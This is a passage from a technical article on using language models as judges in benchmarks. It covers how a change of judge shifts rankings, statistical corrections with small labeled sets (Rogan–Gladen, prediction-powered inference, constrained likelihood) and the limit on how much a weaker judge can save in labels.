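| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.9% | 83.4% | −6.5 |
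| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.9% | 87.0% | +0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 83.5% | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 83.0% | 77.5% | −5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 74.9% | −4.4 |

With GPT-5 mini as the judge, Gemini 3 Pro leads by three points. With Omni-Judge, Kimi K2 Thinking leads and Gemini is nearly tied with GPT-5 for second. The other four models keep their order, so the ranking changes only because Gemini loses 6.5 points while Kimi loses none. If Omni-Judge had lowered all five scores equally, the ranking would have stayed the same.

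For every model, the gap between the two judges' scores was largest in the hardest of four difficulty tiers. By subject, the gap was largest in calculus, followed by algebra.

Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed, to see which judge was wrong. They found Omni-Judge wrong in 86 cases and GPT-5 mini in 12. Some of these errors were due to faults in the dataset. With those cases excluded, Omni-Judge was wrong in 81 of 84, or 96.4%.

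In most of its errors, Omni-Judge failed to recognize that two answers were equivalent. In one problem, the water in a cone-shaped flask is 1 inch deep when the flask stands on its base and 2 inches deep when it is upside down, and the task is to find the height of the cone. The reference answer is 1/2 + √93/6. GPT-5 answered (3 + √93)/6, which is the same number because 1/2 is 3/6. Omni-Judge marked the answer wrong and attributed the difference to a mistake in GPT-5's equations. GPT-5 mini rewrote the fraction and marked the answer correct.

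Other matches are harder, and a judge may need mathematical ability even when it is given the answer. In another case, the judge had to recognize that n(n+1)/3, rounded up, equals the sum of min(n+1−i, 2i−1) for i from 1 to n. The two mathematicians established this with the help of several language models.

The 96.4% is a share of disagreements, not of all verdicts. If the 100 cases are typical, Omni-Judge was wrong on about 290 of the 338 disputed answers, which is 7% of all 4,181. Any errors that both judges made would add to this, but the audit covered only disagreements and could not find them. Omni-Judge therefore judged perhaps 93% of GPT-5's answers correctly, while GPT-5 solved roughly 85% of the problems. By the definition of Dorner and colleagues, Omni-Judge may not count as a weaker judge here, despite the paper's title. But at 93% agreement, the order of two models is certain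 to be right only if their scores differ by more than 14 points, and the top three models are within about five points of each other.

Two judges can also give a model similar scores while disagreeing on many of its answers, so the scores can hide errors. The judges' scores for GPT-5 differ by only 1.1 points, or about 44 answers, but their verdicts differ on 338. GPT-5 mini alone passed roughly 190 of these answers and Omni-Judge alone passed roughly 150, so most of the disagreements cancel out in the scores.

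The audit covered only GPT-5's answers, for which the two scores were already close. Nobody checked the answers by Gemini 3 Pro, which lost the most under Omni-Judge. Given the audit's result, GPT-5 mini's ranking is probably the better one, but this assumes that the result would also hold for other models' answers. GPT-5 mini is also closely related to GPT-5, one of the models it ranked, and judges sometimes favor models that resemble them.

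In 14 of the 100 cases, the mathematicians found an error in the dataset itself, either a wrong or incomplete reference answer or an ambiguous problem. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference lists four pairs, but there are infinitely many, including (9, 2), since 17 divides 85. GPT-5 described the whole family correctly. GPT-5 mini marked this answer wrong because it was instructed to treat the reference as correct. Omni-Judge marked it correct, but only on the grounds that the four listed pairs belonged to the family. On such a problem, a judge that follows its instructions carefully penalizes the better answer. The 14% is not an estimate for the whole dataset, because faulty references are more likely to produce disagreements.

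The two judges also shared some errors, which comparing their verdicts would not reveal. The problems set aside included 61 that originally came with an image. GPT-5 correctly replied that it lacked the information to solve 28 of these. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. Another problem asked for an estimate of how many numbers up to a million have a certain property. GPT-5's estimate would have earned about 18 of 25 points under the contest's scoring rule, but Omni-Judge compared it with the exact count and marked it wrong.

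A model's score can therefore stop rising well below 100% while its answers are still improving. Ballon and colleagues conclude that a benchmark is a combination of dataset, model and judge, and that saturation depends on all three. Anyone publishing a score should then name the judge as well as the dataset. In Omni-MATH-2, changing the judge moved Gemini's score by more than the gap between first and third place.

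### When the order survives

Changing the judge does not always change the ranking. *Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks in which the judge held a hidden solution. The model had up to 20 rounds to question the judge or submit an answer, and the judge replied only with short verdicts such as yes, no or irrelevant. The researchers then repeated the tests with different judges.

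On 52 hard math problems from Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3 Flash scored between 59.6% and 69.2%, depending on the judge. DeepSeek v3.2 scored between 34.6% and 48.1%, and Kimi K2 between 32.7% and 38.5%. Gemini's lowest score was above the others' highest, so it came first with every judge. The ranges for DeepSeek and Kimi overlap. On 46 logic puzzles, the choice of judge also changed the scores, but weaker models rarely overtook stronger ones.

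Scores changed much more on a task in which models recreated 50 web pages from descriptions. The table shows the results with the most generous and the harshest judges.

| Evaluated model | Judge: Qwen-VL-Max | Judge: Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 58.1 | 42.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 57.2 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 54.5 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3 Max | 52.6 | 30.4 |

Yue and colleagues conclude that the judge affects the scale of the scores more than the order. The order is the same in both columns, but the gaps between the scores differ. GPT-5 mini's lead over Grok grows from less than one point to eleven, while the other three models end up within one point of each other. With only 50 pages, a difference of half a point could easily be due to chance.

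Changing the judge also changes how hard the task is, because the judge's replies guide the model's next attempt. In the web-page task, the researchers also replaced the model that wrote the initial description. The results therefore show how stable the whole procedure is, not how stable the final grades would be for a fixed set of answers.

The outcomes on the two math benchmarks differ because the gaps between the models differ. Gemini 3 Flash led its rivals by more than ten points even in the least favorable comparison, while Gemini 3 Pro led on Omni-MATH-2 by only three. A change of judge that moves scores by five or six points can reverse the second lead but not the first.

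A simulation in *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) supports this explanation for pairwise judging. The simulated judges all agreed with human choices exactly 60% of the time and differed only in which pairs they got wrong. The ranking was much worse when the errors were concentrated on pairs of very unequal quality than when they were spread evenly, because placing a very good item below a very bad one distorts a ranking far more than swapping two nearly equal items.

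Real judges that ranked school texts and student essays showed a similar pattern. When the order of the texts was swapped, Gemma 3 4B kept its verdict on only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4 nano. Yet the two judges' rankings matched the teachers' about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Across 12 combinations of judge and dataset, consistency on very unequal pairs predicted ranking quality well. Overall consistency was a weaker predictor, and its correlation with ranking quality was not statistically significant.

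A judge only has to get the large differences right to sort a wide range of models. Such a judge is less helpful for deciding whether a new model has overtaken the current leader. Brocai and Becker expect close pairs to matter more on leaderboards where the top models perform almost equally well.

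## Correcting a judge with a small set of true labels

With a few hundred true labels, a benchmark builder can correct the average of thousands of judge scores, but this doesn't fix wrong verdicts on individual answers. The three methods in use are the Rogan–Gladen correction, prediction-powered inference and constrained maximum likelihood. Each relies on a different assumption about what the labeled outputs have in common with the rest.

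### Working backward from the pass rate

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from a screening test that makes mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judge models. The judge first grades all the test outputs, which gives an observed pass rate. It also grades a labeled set, which gives estimates of p and q. Solving the earlier formula for the judge score for b then gives

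b = (observed pass rate + q − 1) / (p + q − 1).

The lenient judge in the earlier example (p = 0.96, q = 0.25) had an observed pass rate of 0.939, from which the formula recovers the true rate of 0.189 / 0.21 = 0.90.

The correction is sensitive to error because dividing by 0.21 turns an error of one point in the pass rate into an error of almost five points in the corrected score. Grading more outputs makes the pass rate more precise, but p and q are estimated from the labels, and the formula magnifies their errors too. Estimating p at 0.98 instead of 0.96 would give a corrected score of 82%, and estimating it at 0.94 would give 99.5%.

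Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes all three sources of error. Its core is the approximate variance

[P(1−P)/N + (1−b)² q(1−q)/m₀ + b² p(1−p)/m₁] / (p+q−1)²,

where P is the pass rate on N judged outputs, and the labeled set has m₁ correct and m₀ wrong outputs. They tested the interval in simulations with p = 0.9, q = 0.7, 1,000 judged outputs and 200 labels. It contained the true success rate about 95% of the time, as it should. The usual interval around the raw judge score almost never did, except near the success rate at which wrong passes and wrong fails cancel.

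A valid interval can still be too wide to be useful. Suppose 200 randomly chosen outputs have true labels, which show that 180 of the outputs are correct, and the lenient judge has graded so many others that its pass rate has almost no sampling error. The corrected estimate then has a margin of error of about ±15 points. The average of the 200 labels alone has a margin of about ±4 points, so correcting this judge's scores is much worse than discarding them.

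With unlimited judge scores and a random sample of labels, the corrected estimate has (1/ρ² − 1) times the variance of an estimate from the labels alone, where ρ² is the squared correlation between ŝ and s. The correction therefore helps only if ρ² exceeds 1/2. For the lenient judge, ρ² is 0.07. For a judge weaker than the model it scores, ρ² never exceeds 1/2, which follows from a limit that Dorner and colleagues proved for all unbiased corrections. If p and q are equal, both must be above 85% for ρ² to exceed 1/2 when the model is right half the time, and above about 93% when it is right 90% of the time.

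Lee and colleagues measured p and q for seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena. None was good enough to beat the human votes alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. On Chatbot Arena, the correction with GPT-4.1 mini still reduced the bias in the win rates of all six models tested, and the intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

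### Adding back the average error

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a method from 2023, does not need p and q. It measures the judge's average error on the labeled outputs and removes it from the average on the others. In the version that Dorner and colleagues describe, the judge scores N outputs without labels and n outputs with labels, and

PPI estimate = average of ŝ on the N outputs + average of (s − ŝ) on the n labeled outputs.

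The second term estimates the judge's bias with its sign reversed, so the corrected estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. This holds as long as the labeled outputs are a random sample of the same model's outputs on the same kind of questions.

Suppose the lenient judge passes 93.9% of 10,000 unlabeled outputs. In a labeled sample of 200, it passes 186, or 93%, but only 176, or 88%, are correct. The judge's pass rate on the sample is five points too high, so the PPI estimate is 93.9% − 5% = 88.9%.

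Its variance has one part for each set of outputs:

Var(ŝ)/N + Var(s − ŝ)/n.

The first part is tiny when N is large, but the second is small only if the judge's score is usually close to the true one. For the lenient judge, Var(s − ŝ) is about 0.109, while Var(s), which determines the precision of an estimate from the labels alone, is 0.09. Plain PPI therefore has a margin of ±4.6 points, slightly wider than the ±4.2 points from the 200 labels alone.

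The tuned form of PPI, called PPI++, fixes this with a weight λ:

tuned estimate = λ × (PPI estimate) + (1−λ) × (average of the n labels).

This is the same as starting from the label average and adding λ times the difference between the judge's pass rates on the two sets. In the example, the judge passed 93.9% of the other outputs but only 93% of the labeled ones. This suggests that the labeled sample contained slightly more wrong answers than usual, so its average should go up a little. The weight λ sets how much. The best value is

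λ* = Cov(s, ŝ) / [(1 + n/N) Var(ŝ)],

which is 0.32 for the lenient judge. The tuned estimate is then 88.3%, just above the label average.

Setting λ to zero gives the labels alone, so the best λ cannot do worse than that. The formula for the variance at λ* also makes this clear, because it only ever subtracts from the variance of the labels:

(1/n) × [Var(s) − Cov(s, ŝ)² / ((1 + n/N) Var(ŝ))].

The guarantee assumes that λ* is known. In practice, evaluators estimate it from the same few labels, and a bad estimate can reduce precision somewhat.

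With the lenient judge, tuning reduces the margin only slightly, from ±4.2 points to ±4.0, as if there were about 215 labels instead of 200. A better judge would help more, but by the same limit, no unbiased correction can make 200 labels more informative than 400 when the judge is weaker than the evaluated model.

### Putting bounds on the error rates

In *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) add known bounds on p and q. For example, an evaluator may know from earlier tests that a judge passes between 94% and 98% of correct outputs. Their method looks for the values of b, p and q that make the observed data most probable, while keeping p and q within such bounds.

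The data are counts. A labeled output belongs to one of four groups, which have these probabilities:

- correct and passed: bp
- correct and failed: b(1−p)
- wrong and passed: (1−b)(1−q)
- wrong and failed: (1−b)q

An output with only a judge score passes with probability bp + (1−b)(1−q). The probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities for each output. The algorithm starts from the rates in the labeled set and adjusts b, p and q in 200 small steps, each of which should make the data more probable. If p or q leaves its bounds, the algorithm moves it back to the nearest allowed value.

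Without bounds, this method is about as precise as tuned PPI, but bounds can make it much more precise. If p and q were known exactly, the variance would be that of the labels alone divided by 1 + (N/n)ρ². With 200 labels and 10,000 judge scores, even the lenient judge would then reduce the margin to ±2.0 points, which would take almost 900 labels without a judge.

In their main tests, Shen and colleagues used 50 labels and 10,000 judge scores and repeated each estimate 2,000 times. In one test, the small model Qwen2.5 0.5B classified online comments as toxic or not, and Llama 3.1 8B judged the classifications. The judge caught 93.9% of the errors and wrongly failed 5.3% of the correct classifications. The constrained method was more accurate than tuned PPI on this dataset, a hate speech dataset, and a set of chatbot responses labeled for safety.

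However, the researchers centered the bounds in these tests on the judge's true error rates, which they computed from all the labels in the dataset. The bounds were also narrow. In one simulation setting, each rate could differ from its central value by up to 15%, so a 5.3% error rate could range from 4.5% to 6.1%. Establishing such a range would take roughly 3,000 outputs labeled correct, so someone with only 50 labels would have to get it from another source.

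Bounds taken from the same 50 labels seem to add almost nothing. Shen and colleagues simulated the method with these bounds for a model that failed half the time and a judge that was right 90% of the time on both correct and wrong outputs. The typical error was 4.3 points, compared with about 7 for the labels alone, but their variance formula also gives 4.3 points for the method without bounds.

If the bounds are wrong, the estimate is biased, and more data does not remove the bias. In simulations with bounds centered far from the true rates, a range of ±5% could make the method worse than tuned PPI. A range of ±15% was safer because it was more likely to include the true rates. For a model that is right 90% of the time, an error in p shifts the estimate nine times as much as an equal error in q, because the model produces nine correct outputs for every incorrect one. The bound on p therefore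 needs the most care when the model is strong.

Shen and colleagues also took bounds from one dataset and used them on another, with the same classifier and judge. When Llama 3.2 1B was the classifier, the judge marked as wrong 6.3% of the classifier's correct classifications of toxic comments and 12.6% of its correct classifications of hate speech. With narrow bounds from the hate-speech data, the constrained method did slightly worse than tuned PPI on the toxic comments, but with wider bounds it did better. For the other classifier, Qwen2.5 0.5B, the borrowed bounds helped at every width. These tests don't show whether bounds from one model work for another on the same dataset, which is what an evaluator needs to know when a new model comes out.

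### Labels from an older model

A prediction-powered inference (PPI) correction estimated from one model's labeled outputs can't be reused for its successors, because the judge's bias depends on how strong the evaluated model is. For example, a lenient judge overstates a weaker model's score by more than a stronger model's.

The Rogan–Gladen correction appears to avoid the problem, since it only needs p and q to stay the same. Lee and colleagues simulated a model that was right half the time and took the labels from outputs that were right anywhere from 25% to 75% of the time. With p and q fixed, PPI was biased whenever the two success rates differed, while Rogan–Gladen was not. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows that making PPI unbiased with borrowed labels when the rates differ requires setting λ to 1/(p+q−1), which turns PPI into the Rogan–Gladen correction.

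But we should expect p and q to change, because they are averages over easy and hard questions, and a better model has a different mix of right and wrong answers. Suppose a test has 500 easy and 500 hard questions, and the judge's error rates on each kind are the same for both models. On easy questions, it passes 98% of correct answers and fails 80% of wrong ones. On hard questions, it passes 90% of correct answers and fails only 20% of wrong ones.

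| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, easy + hard | 450 + 150 | 490 + 410 |
| Wrong answers, easy + hard | 50 + 350 | 10 + 90 |
| True positive rate p | 96.0% | 94.4% |
| True negative rate q | 27.5% | 26.0% |
| True score | 60.0% | 90.0% |
| Raw judge score | 86.6% | 92.3% |
| Rogan–Gladen with the older model's p and q | 60.0% | 84.3% |
| PPI with the older model's labels | 60.0% | 65.7% |

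The newer model gets many hard questions right, and the judge is more likely to reject correct answers to hard questions, so p falls by 1.6 points. This makes the newer model's corrected score 5.7 points too low, while its raw score was only 2.3 points too high. The borrowed correction still estimates the gap between the models better, giving 24 points where the raw scores give 6 and the true gap is 30. If the newer model's mistakes are also more plausible, q falls further.

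*Bias and Uncertainty* tested shared error rates on two subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. It evaluated Gemma 3 12B (2025) and Qwen 2.5 7B (2024). The table shows estimates of Gemma's lead in percentage points when Mistral Large was the judge, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

| Method | Biology | Math |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
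| Rogan–Gladen, shared p and q | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate p and q | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| Tuned PPI, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the raw scores put it well behind Qwen, and the shared correction more than doubled the error. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also ranked the two models in the wrong order, with and without the shared correction. Mistral Large got the order wrong because it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its p + q − 1 was only 0.09 for Gemma's biology answers, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's.

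Math is in some ways more worrying, because a check would have found no clear evidence against sharing the correction. The sums were 0.40 and 0.52, and the interval for their difference included zero. The shared correction still showed a clear lead for Qwen where there was practically no difference.

Tuned PPI with labels from each model did best overall, but it overestimated Gemma's lead in biology. Three of its four intervals, one for each combination of two judges and two sizes of labeled set, lay entirely above the true difference. Separate labels for each model therefore do not guarantee a good estimate when the judge is this poor.

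### Trained judges and newer models

Judges given extra training on graded responses can become outdated in another way. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on responses from older models and tested them on responses from newer ones. The questions came from DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 olympiad-style math problems with known answers. The four weaker, mostly older models solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and the five stronger ones solved 42% to 50%.

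As in JudgeBench, the researchers paired right and wrong responses from the same model. They trained nine judges, using three training methods on each of three base models with 8 to 24 billion parameters. All nine did 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points worse on responses from the stronger models than on those from the weaker ones.

Part of this drop may come from harder questions, since each pair needs one right and one wrong response, and a stronger model probably produces such pairs on harder questions. But judges trained on the stronger models' responses instead did better on those responses in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so at least some of the drop came from training on outdated responses.

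Updating a judge did little harm to its grading of older models. Judges trained on the stronger models' responses scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher at grading the weaker models' responses than judges trained on the weaker models' responses. New questions were a bigger problem than new models. Nearly all judges did worse on questions that were not in their training data, in one case by 10.2 points, even when the responses came from the same group of models as in training. A labeled set that reuses the judge's training questions would therefore make the judge look better than it is on a new test.

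Singh and colleagues measured accuracy on pairs, not p and q, so their results can't be used to estimate how far off a reused correction would be. The results are still a reason to measure a trained judge's error rates again when the models or the questions change.

### What to report with a corrected score

A raw judge score with a narrow interval can be misleading. If the lenient judge passes 93.9% of 10,000 outputs, the usual formula gives a margin of ±0.5 points, although the true rate is 90%. That margin covers only the uncertainty from the choice of test questions. *Bias and Uncertainty* recommends stating which sources of error an interval includes and whether the score has been corrected.

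The report should also state how many labels the correction used and which model's outputs they came from. For each evaluated model, it should give p, q and p + q − 1, each with an interval. A low value of p + q − 1 makes any corrected estimate less trustworthy, and a clear difference in this value between models is a reason not to use the same error rates for both. If two models answered the same questions, the interval for their difference should account for this, for example by resampling whole questions with both models' answers.

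Checking whether the old error rates still hold requires labels for the new model, which removes much of the benefit of borrowing labels. Once an evaluator has a random sample of these new labels, tuned PPI can use them directly.

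## The factor-two limit on a weaker judge

If a judge is weaker than the model it grades, no unbiased correction can make 200 true labels worth more than 400, however many outputs the judge scores. Dorner and colleagues presented this result at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. Most judges researchers have measured, including some that are not weaker, fall well short of doubling the labels' value.

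### Measuring a judge's value in labels

The sample efficiency factor τ compares the variances of two estimates of the same success rate:

τ = (variance with the true labels alone) / (variance with the labels and the judge scores).

The variance of an average falls in proportion to the number of labels, so n labels with the judge are as precise as τn labels without it. For tuned PPI, the weighted correction described earlier, dividing the two variances gives

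τ = 1 / (1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)) ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²).

Here n is the number of labeled outputs, N is the number with only a judge score, and ρ is the correlation between the true score s and the judge score ŝ. As N grows, τ approaches 1/(1 − ρ²) and never passes it. For scores of 1 and 0,

ρ² = b(1−b)(p+q−1)² / [P(1−P)],

where P is the judge's pass rate.

The quantity 1 − ρ² is the share of the variance in s that remains once the verdict is known. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a harsh judge has 90% agreement and never passes a wrong answer. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge passes 800 correct ones and fails the other 100 correct ones along with all 100 wrong ones. The passed answers are all correct, so they have no variance. The 200 failed answers are half right and half wrong, so their variance is 0.25. They make up a fifth of the total, so the remaining variance is 0.05 overall. Without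 the judge, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. So τ is 0.09/0.05 = 1.8, and 200 labels with the judge are as informative as 360 without it.

The lenient judge from the earlier examples (p = 0.96, q = 0.25) has almost the same agreement rate, 88.9%. But 92% of the answers it passes are correct, and so are 59% of the answers it fails, so knowing its verdict reduces the uncertainty about an answer very little. The remaining variance is 0.084, ρ² is about 0.07 and τ is about 1.07. With this judge, 200 labels give about as precise an estimate as 215 labels would without it.

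The table compares these two judges with two others that grade the same model, assuming unlimited judge scores.

| Judge | p | q | Agreement | τ | Worth of 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never passes a wrong answer | 88.9% | 100% | 90% | 1.80 | 360 |
| Equally accurate on right and wrong answers | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1.64 | 328 |
| Lenient | 96% | 25% | 88.9% | 1.07 | 215 |
| Passes 90% of answers at random | 90% | 10% | 82% | 1.00 | 200 |

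The random judge has no bias, since it passes 90% of the answers and 90% are correct. It still saves no labels, because the evaluator doesn't know that the bias is zero, and finding out takes as many labels as estimating the score directly. Dorner and colleagues show that such a judge exists for any agreement rate from 50% up to just below 100%. For example, if a model is right 99% of the time, a judge that passes 99% of its answers at random reaches 98% agreement.

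The sum p + q − 1 is a better quick check than the agreement rate. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for any judge that does better than chance,

4b(1−b)(p+q−1)² ≤ ρ² ≤ p+q−1.

For the lenient judge, p + q − 1 is 0.21, so τ must be between 1.02 and 1.27. The measured τ was usually much closer to the lower bound.

### Why no unbiased estimator beats tuned PPI

For yes/no scores, Dorner and colleagues showed that no other correction could give a more precise estimate from the same judge scores. They used the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard result that gives the lowest variance an unbiased estimator can have.

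The three unknowns are b, p and q. One can calculate their Fisher information from the same outcome probabilities that the constrained method uses. It is a three-by-three matrix that measures how sharply the data distinguish nearby values of the unknowns. Information from independent outputs adds, so the total is n times the matrix for a labeled output plus N times the matrix for an unlabeled one. Inverting the total gives the lowest possible variance for an estimate of b. The researchers used a computer for the algebra because it is long, and the result is exactly the variance of tuned PPI with the best weight λ.

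This is because unlabeled outputs show only the pass rate P, and many combinations of b, p and q give the same pass rate. A million more verdicts would determine P almost perfectly, but only labeled outputs show what shares of the passes and of the fails are correct. The best an evaluator can do is estimate those two shares from the labels and weight them by P and 1−P, which in large samples is as precise as tuned PPI.

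Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reached the same result in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* using a different branch of statistics, semiparametric efficiency theory. They found that optimally tuned PPI attains the lowest possible large-sample variance for yes/no scores. They also proved that even untuned PPI has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

### Why a weaker judge cannot do better than double

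If a judge's agreement rate is at least 0.5 and no higher than the model's success rate b, then ρ² is at most 1/2, so τ is at most 2. Dorner and colleagues prove this, their main theorem, by maximizing ρ² over the possible error rates, case by case. A shorter argument, close to the one they use for probability scores, requires only counting outputs.

The agreement rate and the success rate b both include the correct answers that the judge passes. The agreement rate also includes the wrong answers it fails, while b includes the correct answers it fails. So agreement is no higher than b, meaning the judge is weaker than the model, exactly when at least half of the judge's fails are mistakes. Since the judge is right at least half the time overall, at least half of its passes must then be correct.

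So whichever verdict the judge gives, the answer is at least as likely to be right as wrong. Someone betting on whether each answer is correct would do no better by using this judge's verdicts than by always betting "correct".

The variance within a group of outputs, added up over the group, is the number of wrong outputs times the share that are correct. That share is at least one half among both the passes and the fails, so the remaining variance is at least half the share of wrong outputs, or (1−b)/2. The variance before grading was b(1−b). Dividing gives

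1 − ρ² ≥ 1/(2b), and therefore τ ≤ 2b.

This is stricter than the limit of 2, since b is never above 1. The limit is 1.8 for a model that is right 90% of the time, which the harsh judge in the example reaches, and 1.2 for one that is right 60% of the time.

The theorem excludes agreement rates below 0.5 because a judge that is reliably wrong is very informative. If it were wrong every time, reversing its verdicts would give perfect grades.

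On a new and difficult benchmark, b may be below 0.5, and then no judge can meet the condition. The same argument with right and wrong exchanged gives a matching limit. If a model solves 20% of the questions, a judge that marks every answer wrong is correct 80% of the time. For a judge whose agreement is between 50% and 80%, τ is therefore at most 2 × 0.8 = 1.6.

The limit is much lower in the earlier yes/no example of a reversed ranking, where the judge passed every wrong answer (q = 0). Dorner and colleagues show that τ is then at most 1.125, provided the judge is right more than half the time. For both models in that example, τ is about 1.01, so using the judge with 200 labels is equivalent to having about two more labels. The judge's scores correlate negatively with correctness because it fails only correct answers. Tuned PPI handles this by giving the scores a negative weight.

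### Judges that make fewer errors than the model

The limit rises gradually as the judge improves. Suppose the judge makes ε times as many errors as the evaluated model, where ε is at most 1 and both are right at least half the time. Dorner and colleagues prove that τ is then at most 2/ε, and their proof also gives the tighter limit 2b/ε. For example, if the model is right 90% of the time and the judge has 95% agreement, the judge makes half as many errors, so τ is at most 2 × 0.9/0.5 = 3.6.

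A judge need not come close to this limit. With 95% agreement, a judge that never passes a wrong answer has a τ of 2.7, while one that never fails a correct answer has a τ of 1.9. Wrong answers are rare here, so passing half of them loses more information than failing the same number of correct ones.

Omni-Judge, the small model that compared GPT-5's olympiad answers with references, misgraded perhaps 7% of the answers, while GPT-5 got about 15% of the problems wrong. That makes ε about 0.47 and the limit about 3.6. If a judge with an answer key grades 98% of right answers and 98% of wrong answers correctly, and the model is right half the time, τ is almost 13, and 200 labels would be worth about 2,550.

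A judge can also report a probability instead of a yes/no verdict. This can help because a verdict treats an answer that the judge considers 55% likely to be correct the same as one it considers 99% likely. Dorner and colleagues extend the factor-two limit to such scores by first recalibrating them, so that among outputs with a score of 0.7, for example, 70% are correct. They then replace the agreement rate with the "soft agreement", the average of

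sŝ + (1−s)(1−ŝ),

which gives the judge credit for the probability it put on the right verdict. If the soft agreement of the recalibrated score is no greater than b, τ is again at most 2. This version applies only to PPI, not to every unbiased estimator. According to Chen and colleagues, tuned PPI can fall short of the best possible precision on scores that are not yes/no, because it assumes a straight-line relation between the judge score and the true score.

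### Measurements from 2024

Dorner and colleagues calculated the highest possible τ on three benchmarks from the measured correlation between judge scores and true scores. These maximums assume an unlimited number of judge scores and a perfectly tuned correction, so an evaluator using the same judge would get a slightly lower τ.

The answers of GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B served as grading keys for six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The factor exceeded 2 only when the leading models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It stayed below 2 even when GPT-4 graded Llama 3 70B, a somewhat weaker model, and in many other cases it was far lower.

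On MT-Bench, they compared GPT-4's choices with the majority vote of human experts for six models, leaving out ties. Some values of τ came close to 2, but none reached it, even though GPT-4 was the strongest of the six. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, τ stayed below 2 even when the strongest model they tried, Palmyra X, judged the weakest, Llama 2 7B.

The researchers also scored each evaluated model's MMLU answers by the probability that Llama 3.1 405B gave them. These scores produced a higher τ than yes/no scores for every model, but τ stayed below 2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is stronger than the judge, and for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are slightly weaker. τ was slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B, whose accuracy was about 5% lower than the judge's.

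A judge that is weaker overall may be stronger in some subjects, so Dorner and colleagues also calculated τ separately for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. When GPT-4 judged the stronger Claude or Llama 3.1 405B, most subjects had a higher τ than the test as a whole, but none reached 2. τ exceeded 2 in six subjects when Claude judged GPT-4, and in one when Llama did.

Other researchers had reported similarly modest savings. Dorner and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Chaganty and colleagues, in which the automatic text metrics then in use saved only around 10% of the labels. In later work with language model judges, PPI rarely increased the effective number of labels by more than 50% and never doubled it.

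### Results with current models

The models in these tests are now more than two years old. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) measured τ for newer judges on tasks carried out by AI agents. In SWE-bench Verified, agents fix real software problems, and the true label was whether the fix passed the project's tests. AgentRewardBench covers web tasks, and the true label was an expert's verdict. τ-bench tests customer service, and the true label was the final state of the company's database (the τ in its name is unrelated to the factor τ).

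| Tasks | Judges | τ for one success rate | τ for the difference between two |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-6 Sol | 1.13 | 1.08 |
| AgentRewardBench | 15 older evaluators released with the benchmark | 1.64 | 1.30 |
| τ-bench, airline | The three SWE-bench judges and Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.30 | 1.04 |
| τ-bench, retail | The same four | 1.16 | 1.07 |

None of these averages reaches 2, although the judges are not always weaker than the agents by the definition used here. GPT-6 Sol's median error rates on SWE-bench correspond to p = 0.78 and q = 0.60. If the agent solved 70% of the problems, this judge would agree with the tests about 72% of the time, so it would not be weaker than the agent, but its τ would be only about 1.16. The judge saw only the problem description and the proposed fix and could not run the code, so its task was hard in a different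 way from the agent's.

Some of the judges' apparent errors may be faults in the tests. Li had another model, GPT-5.5, review a sample of disputed fixes with access to the official solution. It disagreed with the tests on 41 of 175 fixes that most judges had accepted and the tests had failed, and on 86 of 175 that most judges had rejected and the tests had passed. If GPT-5.5 is often right about these, the judges are better than the measured τ suggests, but it may share the judges' mistakes.

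The last column of the table matters most to someone who wants to know whether a new version is better than the old one. Two versions of an agent tend to solve the same problems, so there is less difference between them for the judge to detect. Under simplifying assumptions, including equal error rates for both versions, Li shows that

τ(difference) − 1 = (τ(single) − 1) × (1−r)/(1−rₑ),

where r is the correlation between the two versions' true scores across tasks, and rₑ is the correlation between the judge's errors on them. On SWE-bench, r was about 0.6. If the judge's errors were uncorrelated, a τ of 1.8 for each success rate would shrink to 1.32 for the difference. Errors that recur on both versions partly cancel out and recover some of the loss.

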